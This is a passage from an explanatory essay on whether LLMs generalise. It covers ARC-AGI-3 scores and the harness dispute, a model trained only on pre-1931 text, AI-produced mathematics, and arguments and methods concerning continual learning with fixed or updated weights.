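The AI completed 80% of the levels and scored 32.1%. ARC Prize chose a harsh scoring rule so that blind trial and error would earn almost nothing. It also limits the credit for beating the human figure, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives this limit as 115% for a level, but the printed formula allows about 132%.) Only actions in the game are counted, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes.

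ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person scores much lower. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the scores rose

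When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, leading models scored about 1 to 4%. A few months later, ARC Prize took the uniformly poor results as a strong sign that all the leading systems shared the same limitations, and said AGI still needed new ideas. By December, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers had scored 54%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, reports that the best contest entries of 2025 proposed a solution, checked it against the examples, and repeated the process until the solution fit. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4% for Anthropic's new model.

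LLM systems later succeeded on ARC-AGI-2, so their early failures did not show a permanent limit. It is less clear whether the improvement came from better reasoning or from practice. ARC Prize believes that developers had, by accident or design, trained their models on a dense sample of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

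As evidence, ARC Prize cites a run by Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, it still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC-AGI material, but this does not show how much the exposure raised its score, since the training data of any model trained on the public internet will include the published examples.

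ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to practise for. It published only 25 games, as demonstrations, and kept 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. The scores below come from the half of the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
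| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a change in the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised the scoring in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

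### The dispute over the harness

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model run in two different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness passes on the model's visible replies from one move to the next, so the model can leave notes for itself, but discards the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which means that when the record of the game grows too long, the record is condensed into a summary and play continues from that summary.

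OpenAI had complained in July about the Standard harness, which made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh at every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, which its own products use. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

Chollet accepted part of the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

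ARC Prize's early trials explain why he draws the line there. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games. Retained reasoning and compaction supply no strategy, so Astra had to learn about each game by playing it.

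ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six reasoning levels. With the Provider Adapter, scores ranged from 96.7%, with reasoning set to "none", to 99.9%. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the harness affected the scores more than the amount of reasoning did.

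One odd Standard result supports OpenAI's explanation. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5% with it set to "low". This is probably because a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. ARC Prize has not tested this.

People playing the games remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the closer match to the human test. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions, because the model can write down anything it will need. On that view, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% mainly reflects how well Astra judges what to write down, rather than whether it can work out an unfamiliar game, which it evidently can.

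Models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same harness and the same set of games. TNW corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from a different harness. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still a very large gain for about two months. The Decoder's comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% has a similar flaw, because Sol's score came from the public games, which are easier.

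### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. Astra, using the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test.

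Astra's notes show part of how it did this. For each game, it invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, which control moved which mechanism and what it planned to do next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For the maze with patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, model the patrols' movements and check its predictions against what happened on screen. This is hard to describe as retrieving a stored answer, though a critic could still say that Astra had learned the general procedure from the enormous amount of code in its training data.

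ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most of the real world.

Another reason for caution is that the test counts only the experience a player gains inside the game and treats all players as starting with the same basic knowledge. A model trained on thousands of similar games starts with much more prior knowledge (P in Chollet's formula) than a human tester, and the score does not reflect this. Astra therefore matched people on one part of Chollet's measure, and nobody has measured the rest.

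The score also leaves out the cost of computing. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Does practice explain the gain?

The best evidence on the effect of practice concerns Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's first model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a comparison by Guanghan Ning, who maintains Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. If Opus 5 had become better at unfamiliar games in general, it should have led on Witness too.

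Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of this kind, though he could not tell from his test what Anthropic had trained on.

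Kamradt replied that a weak result on one unusual game could be an exception, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader but much smaller gains on Witness. Their positions are now close, since both accept some general improvement. Ning's numbers suggest that a good part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 does not extend even to other puzzle games.

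Astra's case is less clear, because the Witness comparison did not include it. Practice cannot explain the difference between Astra's two scores, since the same trained model produced both, but it may explain some of Astra's improvement over earlier models. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers have specially prepared for the test, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

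Even heavy practice would not fully explain Astra's results, because the private games have their own rules, which it had to discover. A model that practises on one set of games and then masters another has transferred what it learned, though only between similar tasks. People have the same advantage, since most visitors to a testing centre in San Francisco have played video games. If ARC Prize or Ning tested Astra on a family of tasks in a format that no developer had seen, the result would distinguish general ability from practice much better than another round of ARC-AGI-3 would.

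Astra, an LLM system, became competent at dozens of games by exploring them without instructions. This is strong evidence against the general claim that an LLM system cannot become competent at a new task by its own exploration. The claim could still be true of tasks that are longer, messier or further from anything in training.

### A language model from 1930

Training a model only on old text is another way to make sure that a task was not in its training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. No one had written about digital computers by 1930, so the training text should contain nothing about modern programming languages.

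The researchers tested the model on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Before each problem, the model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. It then had 100 attempts, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. They repeated the test on models of this type trained with different amounts of computation. For each one, they also trained a modern counterpart with the same architecture on text from today's web.

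The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins. Levine and colleagues chart the scores without giving the numbers, but the axis ends at 25%, so even the modern models solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

Every correct answer from a vintage model was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the input contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the model had 100 attempts at each problem, so it could also have made a one-character change by luck. The evidence would be stronger if the model made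 the right change in most of its attempts, or if it correctly inverted a function that needs more than one edit.

The result supports both sides a little. A network that has read nothing about computers can write a correct line of Python from a few examples, so it is doing more than repeating text it has seen. But the large gap between the twins, which share an architecture, shows that much of an ordinary LLM's programming ability depends on having read modern text. There was no human comparison, so nobody knows how a person who had never heard of a computer would do with the same examples.

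The twins' training text also differs in quality. Old books are digitized with scanning software, which makes many mistakes. In controlled trials, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Poor text may explain some of the vintage model's weakness. On general tests, the vintage model scored lower than its twin on knowledge, even after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, but it scored similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

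Some later material also got through the date filter. An earlier, smaller version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. The filter seems to have caught most of the later material. In a test on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, the model assigned markedly lower probability to descriptions of events after 1930. The conversational version of talkie is less suitable for experiments because the researchers used Anthropic's current Claude models to train it.

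At 13 billion weights, talkie is small by today's standards. In April 2026 the researchers were training a larger version, and they estimated that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If Python scores keep rising with model size, larger versions could show whether a model trained on old text can write programs longer than one line.

### Could a model rediscover general relativity?

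Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of the same kind, which would train a model on text up to 1911 and check whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues cite this proposal as an inspiration. If the model succeeded, it would be hard to argue that it had only retrieved the theory from its training data.

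The current talkie cannot be used for this test, because its training text runs fifteen years past the discovery. A version with an earlier cut-off would have less text to learn from, and one trained only on English would miss much of the relevant physics, because Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. Levine and colleagues hope to add other languages. They also name several other vintage models, including Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis.

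The experimenters would have to decide how much to tell the model. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before. Asking the model to combine exactly these ideas would give away much of the discovery. It would be fairer to ask only for a better theory of gravity, but the experimenters would then need to pick out a promising answer from thousands of bad ones without relying on knowledge of the right one.

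A failure would be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and a model at the level of the original ChatGPT is a poor guide to what a much stronger one could do. A more informative test would include many lesser discoveries made after the cut-off, graded by difficulty. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions such as the helicopter and photocopying, along with Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. If larger models made progressively harder discoveries, researchers could see a trend even before any model found general relativity.

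### New mathematics

Open mathematical problems can test whether the strongest current models can solve something new, without restricting their training data, because a model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that was still open when its training ended. Models have improved quickly at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years ago researchers at OpenAI celebrated when a model scored 55% on school word problems. A group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same problems.

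By July 2026, OpenAI had credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. Mint reports that an internal OpenAI model later solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and then several hundred other open problems within weeks.

Results take longer to confirm independently than to announce. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the internal model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. TNW reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the others. A Lean check is strong evidence, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The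 Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and then at least two years of scrutiny by other mathematicians before it awards a Millennium prize.

If the unreleased model is an LLM system like OpenAI's others, and even a modest share of the results hold up, they refute the claim that LLMs cannot produce new reasoning, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written. The proofs may well recombine known techniques, but so do most published proofs by human mathematicians.

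Recent results in mathematics are weaker evidence about how LLMs handle unfamiliar domains, because mathematics is well covered in their training data and its answers can be checked. ARC Prize had predicted before those results that LLMs would reason successfully where both conditions hold. It also cites a new finding in quantum physics from an automated system that the physicist Steve Hsu described in late 2025, but *ARC-AGI-3* says that efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" is still well out of reach for machines.

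Critics can also distinguish solving a problem from inventing the concepts used to state it. Mathematicians had already posed the problems on OpenAI's list, defined the terms and decided what would count as an answer. The distinction is real, but the two can overlap, because solving a hard problem can require inventing new concepts. When Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots, he introduced the concept of a group, which mathematicians later used throughout their subject.

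The same could be true of some of the 722 manuscripts. A correct proof does not settle this, but mathematicians can look for new definitions in the manuscripts and see whether anyone finds them useful for other problems. That will take years.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that LLMs cannot make the creative leap that such inventions need. The solved problems in OpenAI's collection don't contradict his claim unless one of the solutions required such a leap. Because he claims that LLMs cannot make the leap at all, one clear counterexample would disprove it, while repeated failures would only make it more plausible.

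It is hard to agree in advance on what counts as a leap. If a leap is an idea with no precursors, Einstein may not have made one, since he built general relativity from existing physics and geometry. A leap could also mean choosing a new starting assumption that explains facts the old theory could not. People can test for that, and a model trained only on material from before a certain date is a good subject because the later history is known. Zahavy's argument would be easier to assess if it came with a list of past discoveries that an LLM should be able to reproduce and a list of those it should never be able to reproduce.

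## Can a model whose weights are fixed keep learning?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games, but its weights did not change. Everything it had learned about the games was in its input, which contained the record of play, its stored reasoning and its notes. A person who enters a new profession, by contrast, keeps learning for decades and builds each year on what they learned before. Researchers call this continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new experience and retaining what is learned, without losing earlier abilities.

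People in the field disagree about how serious a problem LLMs' lack of continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calls it a "huge huge problem", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has said it may be easier to solve than it looks. In a March 2026 essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that fixed weights are a real barrier. He meant the point narrowly, and warned readers not to conclude from it that LLMs are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

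### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes gives two clear examples of systems that learn continually: the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Both can choose their next action and permanently change their own weights, and both improve the longer they run. He thinks people who discuss LLMs confuse continual learning with keeping track of information. A database can store a user's favourite colour, but no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

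Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to predict each next move of another network as that network learns the video game Breakout over a million moves. The transformer's weights are then frozen. He asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies it had never seen. He thinks a real transformer could not, though an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could, because it would consider every possible program, including the other network's learning procedure.

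His full case, including what he added in the discussion below the essay, has four premises:

1. A human learner changes the connections in her brain over a long series of steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones.
2. A model with fixed weights has to reproduce the result of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input.
3. A forward pass, the computation that produces one token, contains few steps that build on one another.
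4. The model processes its notes with the same weights every time, so notes about an unfamiliar subject are as unintelligible on the thousandth reading as on the first.

Byrnes concludes that a model with fixed weights cannot build up a new field of knowledge as people do over years. He accepts that it can imitate a few weight updates, so it might match what people learn in one minute.

### How deep is one forward pass?

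A transformer's computation can be laid out as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell uses results from the row below, in its own column and earlier ones, so results can move up and to the right but never down. What the model computes for token 12 at layer 7 can influence token 72 at layer 8, but not at layer 4.

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps. The table gives the serial depth at each cell of a hypothetical three-layer model, first when it reads three tokens and then when it writes three.

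| Layer | Reading: token 1 | Reading: token 2 | Reading: token 3 | Writing: token 1 | Writing: token 2 | Writing: token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Reading a longer text adds columns, but the chain never gets longer than three steps. When the model writes, however, it produces each new token from the top of one column and feeds it in at the bottom of the next. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore carry out thousands of steps in series.

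However, the new column receives very little from the top of the old one. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token carries about 17 bits, while each cell in a large model holds thousands of numbers. The model keeps the earlier activations in a store called the KV cache, but a low layer in the new column can read only low-layer results from the old ones, so the most fully processed results are available only near the top.

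### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that the books do not answer directly, or develop the subject further.

His reason is that each concept is explained in terms of others. A reader has to understand matrices to follow a sentence about eigenvectors, and several other ideas to follow one about matrix rank. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and she would come to understand sentences that had baffled her. If she sent her finished notes back to her earlier self, they would hardly help, because her earlier self would still have all the learning to do.

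To illustrate the depth limit, suppose a model has 64 layers and needs eight layers to understand each concept, on top of those used for the concepts it builds on. While reading, the model could understand a chain of at most eight concepts. But if it could write a summary that made the eighth concept usable after only two layers, it would have 62 layers left for further concepts. The disagreement is largely about whether such summaries can exist.

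A commenter on the essay argued that a model with fixed weights can keep learning. The model could describe a new concept, such as a matrix, in terms it has already learned. The activations stored at the end of that description could then work much like updated weights, because the model would draw on them when processing later tokens. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this, but suggested that RL could train a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, detect when one has failed and try another.

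Byrnes replied that a model's written reasoning only adds more text to textbooks that already contain careful explanations. He does not think any text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra. The commenter still found it plausible that such a text would exist for some near-future model, though slightly less plausible than before the exchange.

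A transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and written reasoning adds serial steps. Stored activations can also carry information about a new concept. Nobody has shown how many layers an unfamiliar concept needs, whether good wording can reduce that number, or whether RL would find such wording. There is good evidence that people learn a subject by changing their brains, but that doesn't mean a machine has to learn the same way.

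Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The model talkie, trained on text from before 1931, would be unsuitable because mathematicians had developed linear algebra in the nineteenth century. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It reports that when a prompt gives a familiar operation a new meaning in a digital logic problem, models revert to the meaning they learned in training. This shows that models have difficulty replacing an old concept, which may differ from difficulty learning a new one. The two difficulties overlap a little, since words such as "rank", "span" and "basis" would have everyday meanings even for a model that had never seen linear algebra.

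The Breakout version is easier to test. Several research groups have trained transformers on records of other networks' learning and reported that the transformers picked up the learning procedure. Byrnes objects that they may have copied the good strategies that appeared late in the records. He suggests ending the records while the original network is still improving, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond the level that network had reached. One commenter offered a published graph as a counterexample, then conceded that it was not one.

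Another commenter trained a small network on 50-step records of a program choosing between slot machines, and the network kept learning up to step 100. This shows that a model with fixed weights can do some learning beyond the length of its training records. But choosing well between slot machines requires only a running average and a count for each machine, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can build concepts on top of one another.

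### Why changing the weights is hard

The obvious remedy is to let the weights change after release, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a network learned before. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the problem appeared in neural network research in 1989.

It happens because different abilities share the same weights. Take a network with only two weights:

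output = (w₁ × first input) + (w₂ × second input)

Suppose the network has learned task A, which is to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, and has settled on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It then trains on task B, which is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now does B correctly but outputs 4 on task A. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would have satisfied both tasks, but training on B alone left w₂ at 1.

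Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing some of the old examples into the new training, which would produce weights that work for both the old material and the new. A second method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Long training can also make a network less able to learn anything new, a separate problem called loss of plasticity.

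### Methods that update an LLM

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights while processing its input, usually by learning to predict that input. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes a version called E2E-TTT, in which the transformer has access to only a limited stretch of recent text and trains on the text as it goes by. Earlier training prepares it to benefit from these updates. In Google's Titans design, the main network stays fixed while a small memory module updates itself when the input is surprising.

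Other methods generate material for further training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and trains on it. In Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, a different LLM writes the material. Its developers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 football World Cup, so that no model's earlier training data could include them. The second LLM turned the facts into news articles, questions, and good and bad answers. Inc. Russia reports that after training on these, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method. The trained models were less reliable on exact figures such as wind speeds, for which searching a database worked better.

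In the preprint that the Rio Times headline refers to, researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights graded practice problems in mathematics and let it edit its own weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions in the main set, the model ended by withdrawing its edit. Each session began from the original weights, so the experiment did not show that improvements can accumulate, as continual learning requires.

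Google's Nested Learning changes the network itself so that some weights update quickly in response to new information, while others update slowly to preserve old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several tests. But its versions had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, and the publication Transformer reports that Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He also points out that people still have to prepare the data these systems learn from.

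### Doc-to-LoRA, step by step

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, present a way to turn a document into weights in under a second. They work mainly at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Their starting point is a slower method called context distillation. One copy of a model sees a document c and a question x, while another copy sees only the question. Training adjusts the second copy until it gives the same probabilities for each answer y as the first:

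minimise KL( p(y given x and c), p′(y given x) )

Here p stands for the first copy's probabilities and p′ for the second's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Doing this separately for each document can take minutes. Charakorn and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network, to produce the result directly:

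1. The LLM reads the document once, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from every layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork uses attention to condense those activations into eight vectors, whatever the document's length.
3. It converts the eight vectors into two narrow matrices, A and B.
4. The LLM adds their product to one of its existing weight matrices in that layer, giving W′ = W + αBA, where α is a learned scaling factor.
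5. The LLM answers questions with the document no longer in its input.

The adapters are small because A and B are narrow. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights, while A and B would hold only 8,000 each. The hypernetwork splits a long document into chunks, makes an adapter for each and joins the adapters.

The researchers trained a hypernetwork of 309 million weights on about 3.2 million passages and on questions about them. Another model had generated most of the questions. The LLM was a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights. The table compares the LLM's scores when it had only the adapter with its scores when its input included the document, which was truncated where necessary.

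| Test | Material | Share of the score with the document |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Short passages, finding an answer | 82.5% |
| DROP | Short passages, reasoning about numbers and events | 65.5% |
| ROPES | Short passages, applying background knowledge | 90.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Long documents, combining facts | 85.7% |
| MultiFieldQA | Long documents from several fields | 48.1% |
| QASPER | Research papers | 53.4% |

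On the 2WikiMultihopQA documents, making an adapter took about 0.2 seconds. Context distillation with 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes and reached only 74.5%. In a separate test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. Its recall stayed almost perfect up to 40,000 tokens, five times the underlying LLM's input limit, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens.

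Scores on longer and more varied documents are about half the original score. The 85.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the LLM scored only 0.339 out of 1 on that test even with the document.

Charakorn and colleagues did not train the method to preserve what the LLM already knew, and it did poorly when they tested for this. They asked the LLM SQuAD questions without the relevant passages, so it had to rely on its own knowledge. It scored 0.201 with only the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in its input, but 0.096 when the hypernetwork converted that sentence into an adapter. Converting an unrelated book chapter lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Ordinary context distillation caused no such loss.

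The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the loaded document, because every question in its training was. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but also removes the new knowledge. The check covers only factual recall, not an adapter's effect on skills such as programming.

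When a commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes called the idea cool but said it was not what he meant by real continual learning. Judging by the experiments, his objection is reasonable. They show a model storing the contents of documents, whereas he asks whether a model can learn concepts and build further ones on them. A related method, Text-to-LoRA, comes closer to teaching skills. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* reports that a hypernetwork can specialise a model for an unseen task from a plain-language description. The description supplies no new concepts, however, so much of the skill presumably comes from the original training.

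*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) found that models could not reliably combine facts from an adapter, the original weights and the input. This is a serious weakness for continual learning, because a new idea is of limited use if the model cannot connect it to what it has already learned.

Model size is less of an obstacle. *Internalizer* (2026) applied the approach to a version of DeepSeek V4 with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, each from the true text before it. That was about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. *Internalizer*'s developers have not yet tested it on real tasks.

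All these methods update networks whose general ability comes from predicting text, so a success would still count as an LLM success. Even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights, the deficit could still be repairable in LLMs. He doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he accepts that a system doing this would be learning continually. He wrote "Time will tell!" about whether it could work.

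### Are notes and retraining enough?

Fixed weights matter less in practice if notes, long inputs and regular retraining can largely replace continual learning. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a more cautious claim, that LLMs would have a transformational impact even without continual learning.

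*Continual Learning Exam* is designed to measure how well LLM systems use experience. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, the agent (an LLM system that acts over many steps) does the work of an engineer who maintains an older processor design. It lists the fixes in newer versions, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes a notice of known faults for customers. It must pass each assignment to reach the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its notes and saved procedures across all 120 tasks.

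The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments when it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. It completed 28 of the 120 series. The researchers take the scores as evidence that sustained learning from experience is hard for current models, but the overall percentage counts every assignment the agent never reached as a failure. The published pass rates can be converted into the share of attempted assignments that it passed:

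| Assignment | Reached | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 85.8% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66.0% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69.1% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85.1% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70.0% |

Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 assignments it attempted (75.7%). Its success rate did not fall steadily, even though later assignments had longer lists of requirements. Experience may have helped, or the series that reached the later stages may have been easier, and these numbers are not enough to separate the two explanations.

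The feedback results are also ambiguous. Scores rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points when agents could revise their work, but a second attempt might have helped without any learning. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that a proper test would compare these agents with otherwise identical ones whose notes were erased before each task. The benchmark can also start an agent partway through a series, so researchers could give assignment 3 to an agent that had done the first two and to a new agent supplied with the same files. Any advantage for the experienced agent would come from what it had retained.

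The evaluation included no human comparison, and the grading was strict because a submission had to meet every requirement, about 27 on average. An LLM did the grading, and it agreed with people on 96.86% of individual requirements. If its disagreements were independent, it would match human judgement on all 27 only about 42% of the time (0.9686²⁷). Many disagreements would not change the final verdict, but some good submissions probably failed.

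The same six models averaged 28.17% in a harness called Hermes-Agent but only 16.75% in one called OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may handle notes better, though harnesses differ in many other ways. Some of the weakness of current agents therefore lies outside the LLM, where developers can address it without inventing a new kind of network.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents' memory, describes current agents that repeat the same errors and fail to improve over a sequence of tasks. A second review, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), reports that agents with high test scores often fail to adapt over long periods or to reuse skills. It attributes this partly to tests that present each task in isolation, which have given developers little reason to optimise for learning between tasks.

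Developers could train for it directly. They could have a model do one task, write notes and use them on a related task, then reward it for success on both. Byrnes's critic expects the same kind of pressure to produce useful notes. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* agrees that RL could eventually produce continual learning, but says that it is expensive and that there are too few open-ended training environments whose rewards a model cannot exploit.

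Frequent retraining would move some of this experience into the weights. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that DeepSeek revised its V4.1-Flash model in October 2026, about six weeks after release. An LLM system could keep notes on a job between updates, and its developer could train the next version on the successful work. Many businesses would refuse to share their internal records, so knowledge of a particular workplace would often have to stay in notes.

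nathom, in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, calls monthly retraining a "bandaid". It improves a model's general picture of the world, but the model's grasp of its current situation still exists only in its input. People compress their experiences into general knowledge and can also recall important events in order. The distinction is useful, but a system with searchable notes can recall events too, so the argument is weaker against a whole LLM system than against a bare model.

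A job that involves fewer new concepts also requires less continual learning. Byrnes's critic argues that AI research may need few new concepts, because LLMs have already learned well-developed ideas from statistics, machine learning and software engineering in training. An LLM system could then automate much of that research even if it couldn't invent something like linear algebra, and the research might produce a better way of learning.

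## Would world models learned from video do better?

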